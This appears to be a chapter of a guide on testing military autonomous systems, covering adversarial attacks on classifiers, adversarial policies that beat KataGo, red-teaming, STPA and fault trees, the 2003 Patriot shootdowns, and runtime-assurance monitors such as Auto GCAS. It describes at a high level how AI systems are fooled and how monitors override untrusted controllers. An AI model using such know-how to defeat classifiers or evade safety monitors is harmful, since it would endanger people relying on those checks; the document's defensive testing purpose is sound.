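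The chapter also warns that ordinary cyberattacks are often a bigger threat than these newer ones. An opponent who can get into the boat's network doesn't need to fool its classifier, so a test programme that spends its whole budget on testing painted hulls may miss the easier attack.

Test results also depend on how much the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the model can usually find weaknesses faster than one who can only watch the boat from a distance. An attacker could get that copy by capturing the boat, which is easier when it has no crew. Testers should therefore test against both kinds of attacker and report the results separately, even if they consider the second more realistic.

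### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

An opponent can also train its own AI to exploit the system's decisions, without corrupting the system's data or sensors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this by training a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

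The attacker won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own. KataGo failed to recognise that the ring was in danger and lost it. The attack was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer during play.

KataGo had played millions of training games against itself, but it never used this trick, so it got no practice defending against it. The patrol boat's steering might have a similar gap if it learned by trial and error among simulated vessels that never tried to trap it. A high average score against those vessels would be weak evidence of how the boat would perform against a hostile crew that had studied it for a month. The 97% figure doesn't carry over to boats, because Go has fixed rules and perfect information. But the experiment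 does show that a system can be excellent on average and still lose almost every time to a much weaker opponent that has specialised in beating it.

### GARD and SABER

In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), its programme on deceptive attacks. The programme's most visible results are testing tools. By early 2022, developers could use a set of open-source tools to learn defensive techniques and try their products against simulated attacks, according to *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* (Miller, 2022).

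APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. It was hard to keep a pattern effective in these uncontrolled conditions, but some patterns still made object detectors report things that weren't there. Attempts to flag the patterns automatically had some success.

Public tools like these are useful as a minimum standard. If a classifier fails against an attack that anybody can download, it isn't ready for service. A pass is weaker evidence, because the developers could have downloaded the same attack and trained against it.

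A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moves from individual models to complete systems. It aims to build a model AI red team that can attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions. DARPA's announcement shows that the agency saw a gap in military testing, but it gives no attack success rates, so it does not show how vulnerable the systems are.

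Germany seems to have a similar gap. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the research institute fortiss, lists adversarial testing among the things the country's defence sector still needs to establish in 2026 and 2027.

### Human red teams

A red team is a group of people who play the opponent. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. They argue that red-teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a whole plan, but in AI has narrowed to looking for flaws in individual models. A narrow red team would look for a pattern that fools the patrol boat's classifier, while a broader one might notice that an opponent could send 60 doubtful-looking vessels past the boat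 in an hour, leaving the operator one minute to check each.

People can also think of attacks that no simulator includes. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA exercise in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A search that varied only the marines' speed, spacing and lighting would not have found these tactics. This is an anecdote about one older system, so it doesn't show how well current detectors work.

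The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, has also used much larger groups. In January 2025 it announced the results of an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models for military medicine, on tasks such as summarising clinical notes. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. (A later section covers attacks on language models and AI agents.)

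Red teams need to agree beforehand on what counts as a success. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) propose that an attack succeeds only if an opponent with stated abilities could feasibly make the AI behave in a way that defeats one of the system's operational objectives. If a painted buoy makes the patrol boat's classifier report a rock, but the boat avoids buoys and rocks in the same way, the attack has caused an error without succeeding. An attack would succeed if a painted hull let an attack boat pass without a report to the operator. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want test reports to state the attacker's abilities, the effect on the mission, and either how often the attack worked or the conditions needed to reproduce it.

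Repeated red-team attacks can wear out the test vehicles. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a red team's assumptions about the enemy may be wrong, and recommends that red teams continue after a system enters service, when they can learn from what real opponents do.

### What a found failure proves

A failure found in a simulator shows that the simulated system can fail under those conditions. The evaluator then has to find out whether the real system fails too, and how often. Suppose the search finds an encounter in which the patrol boat passes 30 metres from a ferry. The evaluator can repeat the encounter 100 times in the simulator with the same traffic but different gusts. If the boat comes too close in 60 of those runs, it has a serious weakness in that situation, and a staged trial with a remote-controlled target boat would be worth the money. If it comes too close only once,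 the search probably found an unlucky gust.

One confirmed failure can be enough to reject a claim such as "the boat always gives way to ferries", but not a claim that the boat makes an unsafe approach in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, because a boat within that limit may still fail occasionally.

### Why finding none proves little

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their two-aircraft encounters, and could not tell whether none existed or the search had missed one. Sitorus and colleagues had examples of both. In two traffic situations, the attacking ships could not have reached the ship under test because of their speeds or positions. In others, one algorithm failed to cause a collision but another succeeded.

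The value of a clean result depends on how likely the search is to find a weakness that exists. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 60% of the time, a clean result reduces that chance to 29%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%.

Evaluators can estimate these detection rates by planting faults. They might make 20 copies of the patrol boat's software, put a different fault in each, and see how many the search finds. The estimate may be too high, because people tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know how to find. But it is better than reporting that a search found nothing, with no indication of whether it could have found anything.

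### Why the number found is not a failure rate

The ACAS X search found near-collisions from 18% of its two-aircraft starting positions. In ordinary simulation, a later prototype had near-collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters drawn from the same statistical model. The search's rate was about 1,000 times as high, mainly because each search had 2,000 attempts and was designed to cause a failure. In the drone study, the share of critical tests rose from 10% to 42% because the search improved; the drone was no more dangerous.

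Counts of findings are even harder to interpret. Evaluators can't calculate a failure rate from the 800 findings in the military medicine exercise without the number of attempts, and even that rate wouldn't describe normal use, because the testers were trying to find failures. A list may also contain many versions of the same weakness. If 35 of the patrol boat's 40 failures involve a tow line, the boat may have only a handful of separate problems. Evaluators should group failures by cause before counting them and report the size of the search along with the total.

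For weather and ordinary traffic, the evaluator can follow up the findings with importance sampling to estimate a failure rate. An opponent's attacks have no stable frequency on which to base such an estimate, because the opponent will repeat whatever works.

### Retesting after a fix

If developers learn that the patrol boat misreads tows, they will probably retrain its classifier. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends rerunning tests of known failures after each change to the code. These tests will catch an old fault that returns, but a pass may show only that the developers have fixed the recorded examples, so evaluators should keep some failures secret.

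Majumdar and colleagues add that somebody must check whether the fix has created new problems. The retrained boat might now mistake two trawlers fishing side by side for a tow and stop in the middle of a channel. The parallel search that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X and TCAS suits this task because it can look for encounters in which the new version fails but the old one didn't.

The evaluator also needs to update the search. When Sitorus and colleagues changed their ship's avoidance rule so that it turned to port instead of starboard, the search they had already trained caused collisions in only 19 of 100 situations, down from 68. The new rule looked much safer mostly because the search was out of date. After more training against both rules, the search caused collisions in 55 of 100 situations with either one.

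The defenders of Go programs had the same experience. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had trained the program on positions from the known attack. The researchers added the other two, which were repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked against the old attacks, but new attackers trained against each defence won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones.

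A fair retest of the patrol boat therefore needs a new search, with at least as large a budget as the one that found the original weakness, and a red team that knows about the fix. If new searches keep finding variations of the same failure, another round of retraining is unlikely to be enough. The programme may have to restrict where the boat operates, or make sure a successful attack does little harm.

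## Planning failure scenarios before the system is fielded

To limit the harm from a failure, planners have to work out how it would unfold and who could stop it. A simulator may not help much, because it often leaves out the operator's console, the radio link and the standing orders. Safety engineers therefore also analyse the whole system on paper. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is included in the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems. It starts by identifying who controls what.

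### STPA in four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, meaning anything the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable. For the patrol boat, these might be a death or injury, damage to a vessel, or a suspicious vessel that passes unreported. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Being within 50 metres of another vessel is a hazard, whereas a radar failure is only a possible cause of one. Analysts who start with causes tend to overlook other causes. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the boat must stay at least 50 metres from other vessels.

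The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows the commands each controller can give and the feedback it receives. Controllers can be people or software. The boat's commander sets the patrol area, the operator can take over the steering, and the software controls the rudder and engine. Each controller acts on a process model, which is its internal picture of the thing it controls. An operator who believes the boat is steering itself will leave the controls alone, even if the boat is waiting for a command.

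In the third step, the analyst checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe. One of the patrol boat's commands hands the steering to its operator. Suppose the boat and a ferry are closing at 10 metres per second, the boat needs 300 metres to turn away, and the operator needs 20 seconds to understand the scene. The boat then has to hand over the steering while it is still at least 500 metres from the ferry.

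| Type of unsafe action | Example in the hand-over |
|---|---|
| Not given | The boat keeps control while heading between a tug and the barge it is towing |
| Wrongly given | The boat hands over while the operator's camera picture is frozen |
| Mistimed | The boat hands over 400 metres from the ferry, which leaves the operator 10 seconds |
| Wrong duration | The boat takes control back when the operator is halfway through a turn |

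Each entry has to include the circumstances, because handing over is usually safe. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work.

The last step is to trace how each unsafe action could arise. If the boat doesn't hand over to the operator near a tow, its computer may have failed, or its decision rule may cover only doubtful vessels and ignore close pairs. The commander may have switched off most hand-overs to reduce the operator's workload. Or the software may treat the tug and barge as separate vessels. The analyst must then explain that error. The information may be wrong, late or misinterpreted, or no sensor on the boat may be able to detect a tow line. The analyst also looks for safe commands that don't take effect, such as a turn that the operator orders in time but the radio link fails to transmit.

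Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, give an example in which two controllers act reasonably and still endanger an aircraft. A drone is coming in to land with little fuel. Its software breaks off the landing because it estimates, from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude, that the crosswind is too strong. The operator's display doesn't show this estimate, and the wind reported from the ground is acceptable, so the operator expects the drone to land next time and requests another attempt instead of forcing a landing. The software breaks off the second attempt too, leaving the drone with even less fuel.

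### A drone flown by a neural network

Bowers and Thomas also applied the method to the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. Agents trained by reinforcement learning flew it in July 2023, in what Bowers and Thomas describe as the first flight test under machine-learning control of a drone in the US military's largest class. The analysts assumed that the AI could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it would be enough.

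One safeguard limited each of the AI's commands to a permitted range. It could not stop two permitted commands that were dangerous in combination, or a series of permitted commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Another safeguard switched the AI off when the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. Testers could not easily change those limits, so they could test the cut-off only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. The remote pilot's display could show that "autonomy mode" was on when the AI was not in control, and a similar display on the patrol boat could leave nobody steering it.

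According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the team applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that the reviews had missed a lot, but weaker evidence for STPA in particular, because no other team spent the same 11 days looking with a different method, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The analysis also came too late to change the aircraft's design, so some of the remedies were only procedural. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design.

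### Failure modes and fault trees

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, engineers start with a list of parts or functions and write down how each could fail, what would happen next, and how anyone would notice. The patrol boat's table might include a jammed rudder, a dirty camera lens and a compass that drifts. Many teams also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to decide which to fix first. The method covers single failures thoroughly, but a table with one row per part has no natural place for combinations of failures.

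A fault tree works in the other direction, from one unwanted event back to its possible causes, which engineers join with "and" or "or". The result is a list of the smallest combinations of faults that would produce the event. If engineers know the probability of each fault, they can also calculate the probability of the event.

Suppose the patrol boat runs onto a tow line only if the classifier misreads the tow and the operator fails to notice. The classifier misreads one tow in five, and in trials operators missed one in ten. If the two errors are independent, the boat will hit the line in 2% of its encounters with tows (20% × 10%).

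But the classifier's and operator's errors are not independent. Operators in the trials received alerts, and a classifier that confidently misreads a tow sends none. If operators miss 90% of tows when they get no alert, both the classifier and the operator will miss 20% × 90%, or 18%, of tows. The boat meets about 5 tows in every 10,000 encounters, so this would cause 0.9 failures per 10,000 encounters, nearly all that its safety requirement allows. The tree's structure is correct in both calculations, which differ only in whether they assume the errors are independent.

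Both methods can also miss accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake controller on an airliner. During a skid, the wheels may stop turning for a moment, and the sensors correctly report zero wheel speed. The controller then registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. An engineer who listed only broken sensors and failed computers would not find this failure scenario.

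A careful FMEA can still find many such problems if it lists functions as well as hardware. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got broadly similar results, though FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. This was a single case study, but it suggests using both if there is time. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the quality of STPA results varies widely with the analysts' expertise, and that the method doesn't directly produce a probability or a severity.

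### Severity and probability categories

US military programmes usually take those two ratings from the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012). A catastrophic mishap is one that could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cost someone a day's work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible. (Environmental damage has a parallel scale.) Engineers combine the severity with a probability to get a level of risk:

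| Probability in the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to happen at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
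| Improbable: so unlikely that engineers may assume it won't happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level can depend on whether engineers count the chance of an accident per encounter or over years of service. Suppose the patrol boat has a collision costing $2 million once in 500,000 encounters. The standard includes an example scale on which anything between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million is remote. Counted per encounter, the collision is remote and the risk is medium. But in ten years the boat will have 365,000 encounters and about an even chance of such a collision. That sounds more like "occasional", which makes the risk serious, and Pentagon rules then require a more senior official to accept it. The programme should therefore choose the unit of exposure before anyone calculates the risk, so that the choice isn't influenced by which result is convenient.

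The probability of failure is much harder to estimate for software than for mechanical parts. Engineers can run a hundred pumps and measure how quickly they wear out, but a hundred copies of a program all contain the same mistake, which appears only in particular circumstances. The probability of failure is then the probability of meeting those circumstances, which an opponent may be able to create. A simulated failure rate can help, but it applies only to the version of the system and the mix of conditions that were simulated.

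MIL-STD-882E states that past data can't supply a probability for a single software function, so engineers instead rate how much control the software has. The highest category is for software that controls something dangerous and leaves no time for anyone to intervene. The next is for such software when its design leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. The severity of the possible harm and the degree of control together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. If the patrol boat always handed control to its operator at 400 metres, the operator would have no real chance to intervene, and the steering software would belong in the highest category.

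For the most critical software, the standard requires engineers to analyse the code itself. This is less useful for a neural network, which has no readable rules.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot's software followed programmed criteria and did not learn from data, but its crews, like the patrol boat's operator, had very little time to decide whether to trust the machine.

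The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in Britain), an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

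American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among eight contributing factors.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. The summary came out more than 20 months after the shootdown (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy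 Jet*).

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes another incident, in which a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy one and bombed a radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. Its task force still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If each had passed each of the roughly 60 Patriot units once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns would then be a rate of less than one in a million, which many engineers would call improbable. But two of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged in the official accounts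 were friendly.

### Rebuilding the Tornado case as a failure scenario

The British findings separate fairly well into sensing, software, crew and procedure:

| Part | What contributed | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because its power supply had failed | A cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure |
| Software | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit many types worldwide, and the descending jet met them | Criteria limited to the missiles Iraq was known to have |
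| Crew | Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms | A short delay, after which the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
| Procedure | The battery could fire in self-defence without a direct data link to its headquarters, and the Tornado's approach route did not take the batteries into account | A safe return corridor, or a requirement for a second source of identification |

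The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but if the whole transponder had lost power, it couldn't have answered in that mode either. Planners should check whether a backup depends on the same power supply, sensor or data link as the system it backs up.

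In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) applied the ideas behind STPA to the accident and found mistaken beliefs at several levels. The Tornado's crew believed their transponder worked, the battery's crew believed the encrypted IFF mode was enough to identify friendly aircraft, and the air wing believed pilots would learn of any fault during the flight. A procedure existed for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the Tornado's crew could not follow it because they didn't know theirs had failed.

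McCarthy already knew the outcome, so this analysis doesn't prove that STPA would have predicted the accident. But some of the warning signs were available beforehand. The Defense Science Board notes that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises. A planner could have written a scenario in which that mode fails while a friendly aircraft descends towards a battery with no data link.

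The F/A-18 case is much harder to reconstruct because so little about it is public. But two batteries made the same mistake, which casts doubt on one obvious remedy: requiring a second battery to confirm the target.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, though it acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. Planners therefore need at least two versions of the scenario. In one, many friendly aircraft are flying, and the main danger is that the crew fires on one too hastily. In the other, dozens of missiles arrive together, and a crew that checks each one may run out of time.

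### The scenario record

Planners should finish with a record that engineers, operators and testers can all use. These entries cover the Tornado accident and three patrol-boat scenarios. The boat times assume a closing speed of 10 metres per second and run until the boat is 300 metres from the danger, where it has to start turning.

| Cause | Warning sign | Time available | Required response | Test |
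|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft's transponder loses power | None in the cockpit; no IFF reply at the battery | About 1 minute for the battery's crew | Check identity by another means before firing | Fly an aircraft with its transponder off towards a battery in an exercise, with no live missiles |
| Patrol boat reads a tug and barge as separate vessels | The two keep the same course and spacing | 30 seconds from 600 metres | Go around both and alert the operator | Simulate many kinds of tow, then stage one at sea with a floating line |
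| Boat recognises too late that it needs help with a ferry | Classifier's confidence falls as the ferry gets closer | 10 seconds from 400 metres | Turn away without waiting for the operator | Use real operators in a simulator and vary the hand-over distance |
| Operator's picture freezes after a hand-over | Time stamp on the picture stops changing | 30 seconds from 600 metres | Warn the operator and switch to a fallback | Cut the video link on purpose during a hand-over |

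If the entry under warning signs is "none", a response that relies on a warning will not work until someone adds a warning. If the operator needs 20 seconds and the time available is 10, more training is unlikely to make up the difference, so the boat must either hand over control earlier or act by itself.

Each entry also needs a named person to keep it up to date. A retrained classifier may recognise tows perfectly but take longer to lower its confidence score on ferries, which would remove one scenario and leave the operator even less time in another.

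## Designing and testing fallback behaviour

In one of the patrol boat's scenarios, the operator's picture freezes after a hand-over, and the required response is to warn the operator and switch to a fallback. Engineers can't build that yet. They also need a trigger, a monitor to detect it, a switching rule, a safe state to switch to, and a way to resume normal operation. With invented figures, the full requirement might be:

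| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The newest picture on the operator's screen is more than 2 seconds old while the operator is steering |
| Monitor | A small, separate program on the boat, to which the console reports the time stamp of each picture it displays |
| Switching rule | Warn the operator at once, then take over the steering after 3 more seconds, or immediately if another vessel is within 400 metres |
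| Safe state | Turn away from the nearest vessel, move slowly to open water and wait there |
| Way to resume | 30 seconds of live pictures, after which the operator presses a button to take control |

The monitor runs on the boat because a lost link would cut off a monitor ashore. If the console's reports stop arriving, the monitor treats the picture as frozen. On a poor link, the picture may freeze and clear every few seconds. Without the 30-second wait, control would pass back and forth too often for the boat to finish a turn.

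Writing the rule down also exposes gaps in it. Suppose the picture freezes when the boat is 600 metres from a ferry and the two vessels are closing at 10 metres per second. The monitor takes over at 550 metres, well before the boat has to start turning at 300. But if the picture freezes at 310 metres, the boat is at 290 when the monitor acts, which is too late to start the turn. The requirement therefore needs another rule, such as one that makes the operator start any turn by 320 metres.

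### Choosing a safe state

The main choices all depend on something that the original fault may have damaged:

| Fallback | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Working engine controls | The boat drifts, blocks a channel or falls into an opponent's hands |
| Loiter near a fixed point | Position, fuel and room to circle | False navigation signals move the boat off the point |
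| Return to base | Position, fuel and a clear route | A faulty boat has to pass through more traffic |
| Reduce function, for example by halving speed and keeping further away from others | A fault confined to one part of the system | The fault is wider than the monitor detected |
| Hand over to a person | A working link and enough time | The operator is not ready |

A boat that stops one kilometre from rocks will drift onto them in about 16 minutes if a two-knot current runs towards them. It could anchor if the water is shallow enough. In peacetime, stopping may still be the best choice in a quiet bay, where a harbour launch can collect the boat within the hour.

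In a conflict, an opponent who learned that the boat stops when it loses satellite navigation could stop it with a cheap jammer and tow it away with its classifier on board. Leaving the area on a compass course would be safer for the boat, but not for any fishing vessels in its path. The commander could select the fallback before each mission, but testers would then have to test every setting.

Engineers can also combine fallbacks. The boat might ask the operator to take over and, if nobody responds in time, turn away by itself.

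A person on board is a more capable fallback than any of these. The US Air Force's VENOM programme flies six modified F-16s with autonomy software layered on their unchanged core avionics, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026). A pilot commands the take-off and can override the software, which keeps certification short. But if a pilot has to step in on one flight in 20, the other 19 landings are poor evidence of how an uncrewed aircraft with the same software would perform. Evaluators should count each takeover and work out what would have happened without it.

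### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance uses separate components for performance and safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which can be a neural network or a human, and a safety mechanism that lets its commands through unless they would endanger the system. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the Simplex architecture, the safety mechanism responds to danger by giving control to a trusted backup controller. The patrol boat's backup might only slow the boat and turn it away from the nearest vessel, which would be useless for patrolling but would let engineers check it thoroughly.

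The hard part is deciding when to switch. The boat must stay at least 50 metres from other vessels, but a monitor that waited until 50 metres would act far too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that obey the limit now from the smaller set of states in which the controller can go on obeying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the smaller set. The monitor has to act before the boat leaves that set, so for a vessel straight ahead

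switching distance = closing speed × (time to turn away + delay in detecting and switching)

If the boat needs 30 seconds to turn away after a 2-second delay, a ferry closing at 10 metres per second gets 320 metres nearer in that time. A fast ferry closing at 15 metres per second gets 480 metres nearer. A fixed limit of 320 metres would therefore work in every test with slow ferries but fail with the fast one.

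Handing all steering to the backup can be more drastic than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the primary controller's command as little as safety allows. If the AI orders 5 degrees of rudder and the boat needs at least 12 to stay safe, the filter orders 12 and the patrol continues.

Both designs help with retraining. The safety mechanism works the same way whatever is inside the primary controller, so Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to verify it again when that controller changes. This would save a lot of repeated verification for a system whose developers retrain it several times a year. Developers would still need other tests, because a new controller may run closer to the limits and trigger the backup ten times as often. Hobbs and colleagues say runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

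*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) deals with cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. It drops the usual requirement that engineers verify the backup in advance and relies instead on checks while the system is running. This could help when a good backup is too complicated to verify, though the checks then have to be right every time.

The guarantee covers only the limits engineers wrote down, and holds only if their model of the boat is accurate. For example, a monitor that keeps the boat 50 metres from every vessel would still let it cross a tow line. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Monitoring also takes computing power and adds software that needs its own verification. But it lets testers try more aggressive manoeuvres,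 because the monitor can intervene if they go wrong.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in F-16s since 2014, with human pilots as the primary controllers. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A pull-up warning sounded in the cockpit and an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to pull up, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

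*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that found pilots are totally incapacitated for 28 seconds after such a blackout. At the speed of the Arizona dive, handing control to the pilot would not have worked as a fallback.

An engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Auto GCAS locates the aircraft from satellite and inertial navigation data, builds a profile of the highest terrain ahead, and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. The system starts the recovery when that path would hit the profile, not at a set height. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the manoeuvre as a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, which the pilot can override.

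The harder the system pulls up, the later it can act. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on a fatal F-16 crash, recovering from a 45-degree dive at 550 knots would take about 2,000 feet at 7 g, but 3,500 to 4,000 feet at 4 g. A gentler system would therefore have to take over at a much higher altitude, interrupting many pilots who were about to pull out by themselves.

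Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it might not prevent crashes if it annoyed them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the system's designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions, its purpose, third.

The programme had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort threshold, to find out what they would consider a nuisance. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. This gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment pilots would no longer object to an automatic recovery and the last moment a maximum-performance recovery would clear the ground. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, which means little without the aircraft's speed and angle.

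Altunkaya and Özkol give a formal version of the rule. The recovery must use the full permitted strength of at least one control, and

smallest value of (aircraft height − terrain height) during the recovery = safety buffer

The system acted too early if the smallest gap is larger than the buffer, and too late if it is smaller. The researchers' own design, tested on a simulated F-16, avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives.

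The patrol boat could have a nuisance budget too. If experienced operators turn away from a ferry at 400 metres and the backup must act by 320 metres, the budget is 80 metres, or 8 seconds.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to earn their trust in the automatic recovery system. The pilots also valued two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches. The risk is that a pilot could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. Test pilots know the system far better than most squadron pilots, so their trust may not be typical.

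### What the record of saves shows

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so one count may be older. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of the kind Auto GCAS is designed to prevent, with 24 deaths.

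This is much better evidence than exists for most fallbacks, because the emergencies were real. But a list of saves leaves out times when the system should have acted and didn't. Even if there were no such failures, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would show with 95% confidence only that the system works more than 78% of the time. The laboratory's claim that it can prevent 98% of such crashes therefore needs other support. Lyons and colleagues give 98% as a design goal, based on past accidents.

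Flight tests supply more data. One campaign included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If all of them succeeded, the failure rate in similar dives would be below about 0.2%. Civil aviation relies on tests even more heavily. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that lands an aircraft by itself, is on more than 2,500 aircraft but had only one recorded real activation by October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). That activation succeeded, but a single success is consistent with almost any reliability.

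The US Navy is also about to start installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Designers of other fallbacks should be careful about assuming theirs will work as well, because the ground stays where the map shows it and pulling up is nearly always right. The patrol boat has to avoid moving ferries, and turning away from one may take it towards another.

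### Failure-path testing and fault injection

A rarely needed fallback can be broken for months before anyone finds out. In failure-path testing, testers deliberately cause a fault, for example by altering a sensor reading or crashing a program, and check every step of the resulting failure from start to end. Causing the fault deliberately is called fault injection.

For the frozen picture, a tester would stop the video during a hand-over and check that

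1. the monitor detects the old time stamp within 2 seconds;
2. the console warns the operator;
3. the boat takes over on time and turns the right way;
4. it reaches open water and waits;
5. it keeps control when the video returns, until the operator presses the button.

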